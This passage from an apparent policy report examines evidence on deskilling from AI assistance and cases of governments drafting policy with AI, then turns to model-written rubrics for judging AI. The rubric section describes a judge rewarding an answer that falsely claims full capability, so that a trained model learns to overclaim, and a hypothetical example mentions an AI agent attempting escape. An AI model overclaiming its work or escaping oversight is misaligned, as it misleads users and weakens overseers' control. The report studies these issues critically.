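The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. Allowing for chance, the drop was probably between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

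But the study is observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that tired or hurried doctors might have found less. The patients were also different. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined.

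These explanations are more plausible because, even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may have lowered detection both with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that AI looked so good in earlier trials partly because the doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at working without it. The data fit both accounts, and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance after adjustment.

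Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built over decades. Osmani suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when software was helping them look, and doctors could carry that habit over to days without the software. This would be closer to complacency than to deskilling. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination. The Polish team replied that its study was "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

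In one such trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
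| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors improved while they had it, but the researchers found no lasting gain after adjusting for differences between patients. The result is reassuring but not decisive, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors still includes a fall of roughly five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this finding a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors naturally improve over so long a period, which could hide a loss.

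They also suggest a way to reconcile the Polish and Norwegian results. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Perhaps performance dips while people are used to having help and recovers after the help ends. An agency that adopts AI drafting is unlikely to give it up, so its staff would be like the Polish doctors. But if the dip is temporary, they could recover with some practice, and the problem would be much smaller than a permanent loss of skill.

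### Programmers who had the answer at hand

The evidence for missed learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign people to learn with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

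The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people need most when they check a machine's work. The researchers think the group without AI learned by getting stuck. The typical person in that group ran into three errors and had to understand each one to fix it, while the typical AI user ran into one. Judges learn something in a similar way when they find that an opinion "won't write".

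Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked.

| What they asked the chatbot to do | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Answer questions at first, then write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
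| Write code and explain it | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Explain concepts only | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People in the last three rows learned well even with AI. Copying out the chatbot's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference, so effort alone wasn't enough. The two top scorers let the chatbot write the code, as the full delegators did, but then questioned it until they understood the result. The lowest scorers used the chatbot mainly for checking, which is a warning for agencies that plan to have junior staff write drafts and a model correct them.

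But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers. The experiment also took about an hour, and no participant's job depended on knowing Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, which do more of the work and require fewer questions from users.

A trial in school mathematics avoids the problem of self-selection. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned groups of Turkish high school students, 839 in all, to practise with or without AI. According to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), students who practised with ordinary GPT-4 did worse in later exams taken without it than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Because the researchers decided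 what kind of help each student got, the kind of help probably does matter. But hints have to lead to a known answer, and an official defining a serious incident doesn't have one.

### Lawyers, consultants and other adults

Most of this research is on students. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) surveys experiments on groups including programming students in Munich, economics readers in Berlin and secondary school pupils in Nigeria. Newer studies of adults are somewhat closer to policy drafting, but each leaves out something important.

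*AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 131 students preparing for the bar exam had to apply legal rules to unfamiliar facts, a good test of the reasoning a regulator needs. The trial compared an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot told to act as a tutor and a structured learning scenario. All three groups used AI, so the trial can show which approach teaches best but not whether students would have learned more without AI.

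Shen and Tamkin cite a more direct test by Wiles and colleagues, in which consultants without technical training used AI for data science. The consultants could do more with AI, but they lost the new abilities when they no longer had access to it. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants hadn't lost any skills they had before the experiment, but a manager who saw only their reports could easily have believed that they had learned to do data science themselves.

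The cost of AI help also seems to matter. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic puzzle experiment that people asked for AI help more often when it was cheaper, and that those who asked did worse once it was gone. Weaker players may have asked more, which would explain part of the difference. The result is still a warning for agencies, because AI drafts are cheap.

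*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, over a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records looked more like reliance on AI tended to improve more slowly, unless they appeared on the rosters of elite contests. The researchers suspect that contests where AI is banned select people who use it to practise more rather than less. If so, AI may widen the gap between ambitious learners and everyone else, and an agency would need tests without AI to tell them apart. However, the data are observational, and the site does not record who used AI.

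### How an agency loses a skill that its staff still have

An institution can become less competent even if none of its employees does. Suppose a junior official drafts the definition of a serious AI incident and includes only incidents that caused harm. Her supervisor sends it back with a note asking about an AI agent that tried to escape and failed. The junior official rewrites the definition, and next time she will probably think of near misses herself. Writing the note has also made the supervisor put into words something she knew from experience.

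With a language model, the supervisor can get a draft in a minute and add the missing clause herself. The definition is just as good and she keeps her skills, but the junior official never sees the mistake or learns from the correction. Senior lawyers have a similar fear about basic research, citation checks and first drafts, which *From Model Design to Organizational Design* describes as former "rites of passage for junior attorneys".

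If new staff never learn a skill, the institution loses it as older staff leave. In a hypothetical agency, all 40 officials learned to draft before AI. Each year a tenth of the staff leave, and the agency replaces them with people who have only ever edited a model's drafts. If everyone is equally likely to leave, about 24 of the original officials remain after five years and 14 after ten. By then most of the staff lack the skill, even though nobody has forgotten it. The loss is faster if the most experienced people retire first.

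The agency might look stronger for a while. If it hires fewer juniors because of AI, the average experience of its staff goes up. As long as one veteran still reads every important draft, the quality may not change until she retires.

An agency can also lose knowledge that no single person had. One official may know the law, another how companies test their models, and a third why an earlier definition failed in court. When they have to write a rule together, they find out where their knowledge conflicts. If each can get a complete draft from a model without asking the others, they may stop discovering these conflicts, even though all three still work there and know as much as before.

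This loss of skill isn't inevitable. A supervisor can still give the first draft to a junior, and an agency can hire people who learned to draft elsewhere, as long as other employers still train them. A junior official who questions a model closely might learn faster than one with a busy supervisor. The example of 40 officials assumes that people who only edit never learn to judge, and researchers would need to test that assumption.

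### Does competence fall by 8% a year?

One paper does put a number on institutional decline. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models governments that gradually hand decisions to very capable AI. "Capacity" here means an institution's ability to contest and change what the AI recommends. In words, the equation is:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

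An institution that delegated everything and never used its own judgment would lose 17% of its remaining capacity each year, and more than half of its original capacity within four years. In Sahoo's main scenario, recovery becomes practically impossible after 15 to 20 years.

The earlier works cited as the basis for the 8% and 9% rates are a poor match for the claims in the appendix. Sahoo cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* for the claim that people lose 10–20% of a complex cognitive skill per month without practice, and a paper on a serial reaction time task for the decline of professional expertise. Sahoo also cites an article in *The Nation*, *The Pentagon's private army*, for the claim that the US Defense Department's technical capability fell by 10–12% a year, and an essay on superintelligence and corporate capitalism for what institutions lose when people change roles.

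The arithmetic is also wrong. Sahoo cites an experiment as showing that people's ability to correct AI gets 10–15% worse each month, then uses it to support an annual rate of 10–15%. A monthly loss of 10% compounds to 72% over a year. Elsewhere in the appendix, Sahoo equates 10–20% a month with 60–95% a year, but still settles on 9%.

Sahoo also tests the model against US federal budgets. He says that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. If $150 billion were 86% of the budget, total federal spending would have been about $174 billion, but the US government spends trillions. Even correct figures would be weak evidence of whether officials' judgment had declined.

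Sahoo varies the two rates and finds that the point of no return always arrives, after anywhere from 8 to 50 years. The equation guarantees this decline because it leaves out hiring, training and practice, which could raise capacity. The feedback that Sahoo describes, in which weaker institutions delegate more and so become weaker still, is worth taking seriously as a hypothesis. But the figures provide no basis for estimating how long a regulator has.

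### What no study has measured

No known study has tested how well policy staff work without AI, both before their agency adopted it and years later. Nor has anyone measured whether people who stop drafting get worse at reviewing drafts, how much practice would restore the skill, or how quickly an institution's competence falls as experienced staff leave. No estimate of the annual rate of decline is therefore credible, including an estimate of zero.

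Existing data won't fill the gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of how people use AI cover millions of interactions but don't show what anyone learned, while the experiments that do measure learning have about a thousand participants at most. Agencies that have already switched to AI drafting can no longer measure how skilled their staff were before the switch, unless they kept old drafts and reviewers' comments.

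Even a simple test without AI can be difficult to run. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did after the researchers gave stricter instructions. The researchers eventually switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings to make sure people weren't using AI.

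## What has happened where governments used AI to draft policy?

There are no long-term tests of officials' skills, so the most direct evidence on AI drafting comes from a few governments that have tried it. The cases are recent, and in two of the most embarrassing ones it isn't certain what AI wrote.

### A draft rule in twenty minutes

The US Transportation Department, whose rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals, has the most ambitious known plan to draft regulations with AI. In December 2025, more than 100 of its employees, including senior lawyers and rule writers, attended a demonstration of the department's version of Gemini, Google's language model. The news organisation ProPublica reconstructed the event from records and interviews with six staff members. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing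 regulations and staff could do the rest.

The presenter asked the audience for a topic and entered its keywords into Gemini. Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency explains a planned rule and invites comments, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule.

It's unclear what the 80% to 90% refers to. It could be about right as a share of the words, because the preamble that explains a rule is often much longer than the rule. Another employee remembered the presenter calling most of what goes into preambles "word salad". But the preamble also contains the agency's legally required reasons, and someone drafting them may find that the rule doesn't "write", as judges put it, because the reasons don't hold up. The demonstration also gave the model only a few keywords, far less than the detailed instructions that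 a British department sends to parliamentary counsel, although a real rule writer might give it much more.

In January 2026, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting that a rule should go from idea to complete draft in 30 days, ready for the White House office that reviews regulations. He said getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He also said, "We're flooding the zone," and, according to the meeting notes, that the department didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one, just one that was "good enough."

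A 20-minute draft could in principle leave almost a month for careful review. But complex rules can take months or years to write, and Zerzan seemed to want more of them. Suppose a team has 1,200 hours a year for review. If AI raises its output from four drafts a year to 20, the review time for each draft falls from 300 hours to 60. The department also had fewer people to review drafts, with a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in about a year, including more than 100 attorneys. One employee thought the presenter saw the staff's future job as proofreading the machine's work.

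ProPublica's account relies heavily on anonymous staff, some of whom were alarmed by the plan, and the Department of Transportation did not respond to ProPublica's questions. Zerzan called the department the first agency "fully enabled" to draft rules with AI, but two technology officials in the administration were sceptical, and one dismissed such claims as marketing. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished in January. Since then, nobody has publicly identified any published transportation rule as drafted by AI.

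In August, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued a general policy on its own use of AI. When staff use AI for a final document, "a qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate the results. But the policy doesn't define validation, and people often check machine output less carefully than their job requires.

The same policy has the department automatically delete prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff must first copy anything that counts as an official record into a separate system, so somebody has to recognise within a week that an exchange with the model is worth keeping. Otherwise, an investigator could not find out later whether an official gave Gemini three keywords or thirty pages of instructions, which would make it much harder to tell how much of the thinking was the official's.

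The policy is dated 26 August, but its effective date still reads "JULY XX, 2026". Nothing suggests AI caused this error. Government offices published documents with mistakes like this before they had language models, so an error in an AI-assisted document doesn't show that AI has made the office more careless.

### SweetREX and the work of keeping a rule

In the summer of 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative associated with Elon Musk, presented the US housing department with SweetREX, a tool that looks for regulations to eliminate. The tool is named after DOGE associate Christopher Sweet. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* describes the tool's creator as a third-year economics undergraduate and says it runs mainly on Gemini.

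*SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a reviewer guide with slides, explains how the tool works. The model receives each section of a regulation together with the statutes that authorise it. Following more than 8,000 words of prompts, it decides whether the law requires the section and marks clauses that could be removed. Officials record their responses in a spreadsheet. The software then drafts the documents needed for the repeal and groups public comments by argument. Officials choose which arguments to include, and the software writes the final rule.

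The guide describes elimination as "the default case", and officials had to do different amounts of work depending on what they wanted.

| The tool's finding | If the official agrees | If the official disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| The law does not require the section | The section goes, with no further review of its content | Writes three or four sentences on why it should stay, then looks for parts to delete |
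| The law requires the section | Looks for parts to delete | Writes about one sentence on why it should go |

Asking officials to write down their reasons is a good way to make them think. But they had to do more of this thinking to keep a rule than to delete it, and none to accept a deletion the model proposed. When they accepted one, the model's explanation could become the agency's justification without anyone having tested it. The Ming emperor faced a similar choice with the slips on which his secretaries drafted replies for him.

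Some of the most important choices came before the housing officials opened the spreadsheet. The prompts contain nine criteria for finding fault with a regulation. A few are mostly legal, such as whether a rule goes beyond its statute. Others require policy judgment, such as whether the costs to private parties appear to outweigh the public benefits. People other than the housing officials wrote these criteria for the model to apply. The officials could only contest the results one row at a time, so an official might become very good at disputing individual deletions without ever having to say what makes a housing rule worthwhile.

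DOGE argued that the tool would free lawyers and policy staff for more valuable work while leaving every decision to them. On one slide, it estimated that drafting the documents for a section would take half an hour instead of ten hours. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department employee called the presentation's assumptions about reviewing public comments "wildly incorrect" because that work often took weeks, even when the department was in a hurry.

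The results are uncertain. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations*, which relies on Washington Post reporting, says DOGE had already deleted more than 1,000 regulations, citing a presentation that gave a figure of 1,083 for the housing department. But a person familiar with the released documents told FedScoop that they don't show whether the department rescinded or wrote any rule because of SweetREX. The figure more likely counts the sections the tool had reviewed, which the Center for Progressive Reform puts at more than a thousand. An employee at an agency that tested the tool said it had made several errors, according to the Daily Beast. Nobody has published a count of those errors or of how many the reviewers caught, and judging the reviewers would require both numbers.

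### South Africa's invented references

South Africa's draft national AI policy got as far as publication. Its timeline appears in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government's news service:

- On 25 March 2026, Cabinet approved the draft for public comment, in a decision that also covered a special sitting on 1 April.
- On 10 April, the government published it and gave the public two months to respond.
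- On 26 April, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because its reference list contained fictitious sources.

Journalists exposed the fictitious references, and the department then confirmed the problem. Malatsi spoke of "various fictitious sources" without giving a number. He said the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them properly. This explanation is convincing, but it covers only the references and doesn't establish that AI wrote the policy's definitions or proposals.

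The number of people who could have stopped the draft is more striking than the mistake. Malatsi promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance, so the department had people whose job was to check the text. The draft then went to Cabinet. Nobody at either stage prevented its publication, although trying to look up the sources would have revealed the problem.

Several rounds of review offer much less protection if each reviewer relies on the others. Suppose three reviewers would each catch an invented reference four times out of five. If they check independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the last two don't check because they assume the first already has, the chance rises to 20%. That assumption is reasonable for cabinet ministers, because checking a bibliography is a poor use of their time, but less reasonable for the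 department's own quality assurance staff.

The South African officials' failure looks more like automation complacency, or perhaps a shortage of time, than a loss of skill. Looking up a reference takes more patience than judgment, and the officials could presumably do it. A rule that somebody must open every source would probably have prevented the failure.

Outsiders caught the problem less than 16 days after publication, while the draft policy was still open for public comment. This is evidence against the fifth link in the argument, that failures go unnoticed. But invented references are unusually easy for outsiders to find and prove. If the draft had instead left out an important kind of risk, the minister could have defended the omission as a policy choice.

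### Did AI write the teen pregnancy grant criteria?

Many people have read a similar lesson into a US court ruling of August 2026. The case concerned grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, for which Congress had provided $101 million that year. In June, the US health department published new criteria for applicants. Among other things, applicants had to teach abstinence and "body literacy", the department's term for understanding how a healthy body works. Two local governments and two nonprofits sued.

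In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily blocked the department's new policy. He remarked that the department had cited studies that appeared either not to exist or not to support its claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". According to a declaration filed by the plaintiffs, five of the seven cited articles could not be found as cited. Two seemed to be made up, and the other three had titles resembling those of articles in different journals.

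Cooper was describing how the citations look. He did not find that the department had used AI, and his ruling did not require that finding. Techdirt's headline, *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), therefore overstates the order. The order stops the department from applying the policy, regardless of whether AI wrote it.

The citations also played a small part in the ruling, and Cooper's main reasons would have applied even if all seven articles had been genuine. For example, the department had banned material that "normalizes" sexual activity among minors without defining the term. Hennepin County lost an existing grant partly because its course supposedly did this, and it could only guess what it should have changed. Most of the money was meant for copying programmes already proven to work, yet the department required applicants to teach body literacy while acknowledging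 a near absence of standards for it. Cooper also found no adequate explanation for requiring abstinence education everywhere, especially since Congress had set aside another $35 million for it.

These are failures in drafting concepts. The judge called the criteria a rubric and found that applicants couldn't tell how to satisfy it. The case would be strong evidence that AI drafting weakens oversight if a model had written the rubric and officials had been unable to see its faults.

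But the department had good reason to know about some of the faults. In July 2025, it issued a notice with several of the same requirements. Another judge struck that notice down in October, finding that it was so vague that grant recipients could barely understand it and that the department had given no reasoned explanation for it. Eight months later, the department brought back much of the same language. Competent officials may repeat a policy after a court has explained its faults because their leaders want it. If that happened here, better drafting skills would have made little difference.

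The doubtful citations fit a pattern of poor checking. Techdirt notes that the department's "MAHA Report" of May 2025 cited studies that nobody could find, and that many people suspected AI then too. If AI was the cause both times, the department still wasn't checking its references after a year of bad publicity.

### Sorting 50,000 responses in Britain

Some governments have given AI narrower tasks and checked the results. The UK government's tool Consult sorts responses to public consultations into themes. It processed more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the work.

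Reading 50,000 responses at one minute each would take a person more than 800 hours, or about 22 working weeks. The software costs roughly half a penny per response. These savings are large enough to change what a government can realistically ask the public. Officials still decide what to do about the themes Consult identifies, so it leaves them much more of the policy work than a tool that writes the rule would.

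The checks were substantial compared with what is known of the other cases, but 22 hours is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have reread everything. If they spent a minute on each response they checked, they could have read about 1,320, or 2.6% of the total.

A random sample of 1,320 responses is large enough to estimate the tool's overall error rate, but it is much worse for finding rare arguments. If the tool puts 5% of responses under the wrong theme, the sample would estimate that rate to within about 1.2 percentage points, which is precise enough to decide whether to trust the overall picture. But if only ten people out of 50,000 raise a particular objection, the chance that the sample includes even one of them is about 23%. The experts would probably never see the objection if the tool had filed all ten under a broader theme.

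That matters because a consultation isn't a vote. A regulator that proposes a harm-based definition of AI incidents might receive thousands of similar letters about the cost of reporting and three from engineers who explain why near misses matter. The engineers' letters could be the most useful ones. Someone reading every response might see their value at once, or might skim past them after several weeks of reading. Checkers could improve their chances of finding such letters by looking closely at the responses that fit no theme well, as well as at a random selection.

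It's also unclear how much practice Consult takes away from officials. If contractors used to sort the responses, officials lose none. But if junior officials used to read them, those officials lose a chance to learn what people affected by a policy worry about and how they argue. The figures for time and cost can't show whether that has happened.

American agencies are starting to use AI in similar ways. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a model to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a proposed rule. The Transportation Department uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Former officials warned that courts might overturn rules made this way, because agencies must show reasoned decision-making and usually can't explain how a model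 reached its conclusions. The warning seems more serious when officials accept a model's sentiment score without checking it than when they can check a theme it identified by reading the comments.

### Explaining a bill that people have already written

New Zealand came closer to using AI for drafting in a trial where it wrote explanatory notes, which accompany bills in Parliament and explain their purpose. Officials have usually settled the policy, and legislative drafters have turned it into clauses, before a note is needed. The model is therefore describing a finished text, and a reviewer can check the note against the bill clause by clause.

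Asking a model to write a note on a bill is much safer than asking it for a rule on a given topic, because a reviewer can check the note against the bill. If the note gives companies five days to report an AI incident and the bill gives them fifteen, the reviewer can establish which is right. A mistake in the note also doesn't change the law, although it might mislead a member of Parliament who reads only the note, or a court that later consults it.

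Letting a model write the explanations could still remove a useful check. A drafter who has to explain a clause in plain language may notice that it doesn't do what the department wanted, just as parliamentary counsel often find gaps when they try to turn instructions into law. A model will usually produce a smooth explanation of any clause, even a faulty one. It might help if the drafter wrote the explanation and the model listed situations in which each clause would give a surprising result. Both could also write a note and the two could be compared, but that would save no time.

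No evaluation of the trial is publicly known, so we cannot tell whether the AI notes were accurate, how heavily people edited them, or whether the drafters who reviewed them still noticed faults in the bills. The trial is better suited to answering these questions than any of the American cases, because legislative drafters write explanatory notes regularly and in a similar format, and old notes written without AI are available for comparison.

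### Why nobody knows how often AI drafting goes wrong

The South African and health department cases became public because something went wrong, so they don't show how well governments usually check AI drafts. An official who carefully corrects a model's draft and publishes a good policy has little reason to announce how she wrote it. Suppose there have been ten failures worldwide. The failure rate would be one in five if governments have published 50 AI-drafted policies, but one in 500 if they have published 5,000. Nobody has counted the policies, so both rates are possible.

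The count of failures is no more reliable, because journalists and opposing lawyers can expose an invented reference in an afternoon, whereas a poorly chosen definition may never be noticed. Known failures therefore probably overstate how often AI-drafted documents contain absurd mistakes, and they are weak evidence of how often those documents contain subtle ones. Any failure rate would also need to be compared with the rate for policies people wrote without AI, some of which also have bad citations and vague definitions.

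Agencies could supply much of the missing information, but outsiders have had trouble getting it. The advocacy group Democracy Forward sued in October 2025 after four federal bodies, including the housing department, allegedly failed to answer its requests for records about AI in rulemaking (Mintz, 2025). The group later obtained the SweetREX documents through such requests. The housing department's public inventory of AI uses doesn't list SweetREX, according to FedScoop.

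The U.S. Department of Transportation does publish a list of its AI uses, the *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The list's catalogue entry was updated in October 2026 but gives a reporting period that ended in November 2025, a month before the Gemini demonstration. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. Dooling argues that undisclosed AI drafting may also escape legal challenge.

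Even a complete list of AI-drafted policies and their errors would not show whether anyone's competence had declined, because each case shows performance at only one point in time. South Africa's reviewers missed the invented references in 2026, but nobody knows whether they would have caught them in 2020. To tell whether reviewers have become worse or were never very good, researchers would need an earlier test of the same people, or a test of similar staff who still write their own drafts.

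The Transportation Department's plan is ambitious and its rules have measurable effects on safety, but it would be hard to tell whether AI drafting had made those rules worse. The department lost more than 100 attorneys before the plan became public. If its rules get worse over the next few years, the departures or the pressure to produce more rules in less time could explain the decline as well as the AI drafts could. Researchers could separate these causes only if some of the department's offices adopted AI drafting later than others that had lost similar numbers of staff. They would also need the department to keep its prompts for longer than a week.

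## What changes when AI writes the standards by which AI is judged?

A government policy usually has some outside readers, and in South Africa they caught the invented references within about two weeks. Far fewer outsiders read the standards that developers use to train and test AI models. Many of these standards are rubrics, and a single test can contain tens of thousands of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that language models now write most of them. When one model writes the criteria and another applies them, a mistaken criterion can affect what the next model learns before any person has read it.

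### How a rubric becomes a score

A rubric for a language model is usually a list of yes-or-no criteria for its answers. Another model, called the judge, checks whether an answer meets each one. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, works this way, with 5,000 test cases and 48,562 criteria written by people. Meeting a criterion adds or subtracts a set number of points.

Suppose a user describes crushing chest pain. The rubric gives ten points for telling them to call an ambulance and three for using plain language. A friendly, clear answer that never mentions an ambulance gets 3 points out of 13, or 23%. If the rubric's author had left out the ambulance criterion, the same answer would get 3 out of 3, or 100%.

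In testing, developers average such scores to compare models. In training, a model typically writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores them, and the training process makes answers like the high scorers more likely. A forgotten criterion can therefore teach the model to leave out the ambulance, whereas in a test it produces a misleading number that a better test can correct.

### From a human aim to a model's verdict

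*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which this went wrong. A user asked for Java code that would convert database queries from SQL into the form used by MongoDB, "to handle all the cases", which no program can realistically do.

*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) includes typical instructions for having a model write criteria. The model sees only the user's request. It identifies the task and its constraints, sketches what a strong answer would cover, lists likely mistakes, and then writes four to seven questions that a judge can answer one at a time.

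In the database case, the model's rubric required answers to use a particular software library that the user hadn't mentioned and to handle "all the cases". The human rubric required an answer to admit that handling every case was unrealistic, say which queries it would support and provide code for those. One candidate answer falsely claimed to handle everything, while the other explained the problem and offered a version with a limited scope. People preferred the honest answer, but the judge using the model's rubric preferred the misleading one.

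The table follows the mistake through each step. The developer's aim is an illustration, as is the last step.

| Step | What happens | What a person could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sets an aim | "Give useful, honest help with code" | The aim doesn't cover impossible requests |
| A model writes the criteria | "All the cases" becomes a requirement | No honest answer could meet it |
| A model scores the answers | The misleading answer wins | The verdict is wrong, if someone reads both answers |
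| Developers train a model on the scores | The model learns to overclaim | Users complain about code that doesn't work |

A reader can get through the criteria in a minute, but has to know enough about databases to see that the request is impossible. Comparing two answers side by side makes the problem easier to see. After training, the problem is spread across thousands of answers and is hard to trace to one bad criterion.

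Some projects have people check the process. In *R2-Write* (2026), which trains models to write better, Claude wrote the rubrics and models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek scored answers in 100 sampled cases. Three human experts then reviewed the evaluations and agreed with about 90% of them. This is good evidence that the scoring was sensible. But the evaluations were already finished, and a reviewer can agree that an answer earned its points without noticing that the rubric left something out. Asking the experts to write their own criteria first would have tested the rubrics more directly.

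### How far model-written rubrics fall short

Zhang and colleagues made that comparison on a larger scale. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better answer. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The researchers then had seven models pick the better answer in each pair, using no rubric, a rubric the model had written itself, or the human-written rubric. The table shows four of the seven models.

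| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Judges using their own rubrics did only slightly better than the 50% they would get by guessing. Human-written rubrics raised the accuracy of all seven judges by 22 to 28 percentage points. Having a model write more criteria or revise them repeatedly made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash was right 75% of the time with two criteria drawn at random from the human list, but at most about 59% of the time with its own criteria, however many it used.

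The researchers also compared the models' criteria with the human list. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and the one that recovered the most started from broad criteria that people had chosen. Between 54% and 76% of the models' criteria matched nothing on the human list. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, but some may have been reasonable points that the annotators left out.

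The gap was widest on safety. Judges using their own rubrics usually chose the right answer in only 25% to 39% of the safety pairs, worse than guessing, while those using human rubrics were right about 90% of the time. The models often left out the criterion that a good answer should refuse. Only about 80 pairs concerned safety, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports a similar weakness in medical rubrics, where models capture the general intent of human rubrics but miss detailed criteria grounded in clinical practice.

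These results probably exaggerate how often model-written rubrics fail in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confidently worded. People supplied both the human rubrics and the "right" answers, which gives the human rubrics an advantage. An institution that has one busy person write its criteria is unlikely to match the quality that two annotators and a senior reviewer achieved. Newer models may also have narrowed the gap.

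The survey of rubric research warns that a bad model-written rubric may be worse than none. In RubricBench, though, all seven judges did at least slightly better overall with rubrics they wrote themselves than with none. A developer who can't afford to have people write criteria may still gain from model-written ones. But a tidy list of criteria may give people more confidence in the scores than a few extra points of accuracy justify.

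Good criteria don't guarantee good scoring. In one case, a human-written rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement, but chose it anyway because it had the better explanation. Checking whether a standard works therefore requires looking at verdicts as well as criteria.

None of this research tested whether people become worse at writing or checking rubrics when they rely on model-written ones, though it does show why those skills would still be useful.

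### Finding out what you want by grading

People often can't write a complete rubric in advance. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira, 2024) presents a tool that suggests criteria for evaluating a model's output and helps people turn them into automatic checks. Its users needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them define the criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen. The researchers called this "criteria drift".

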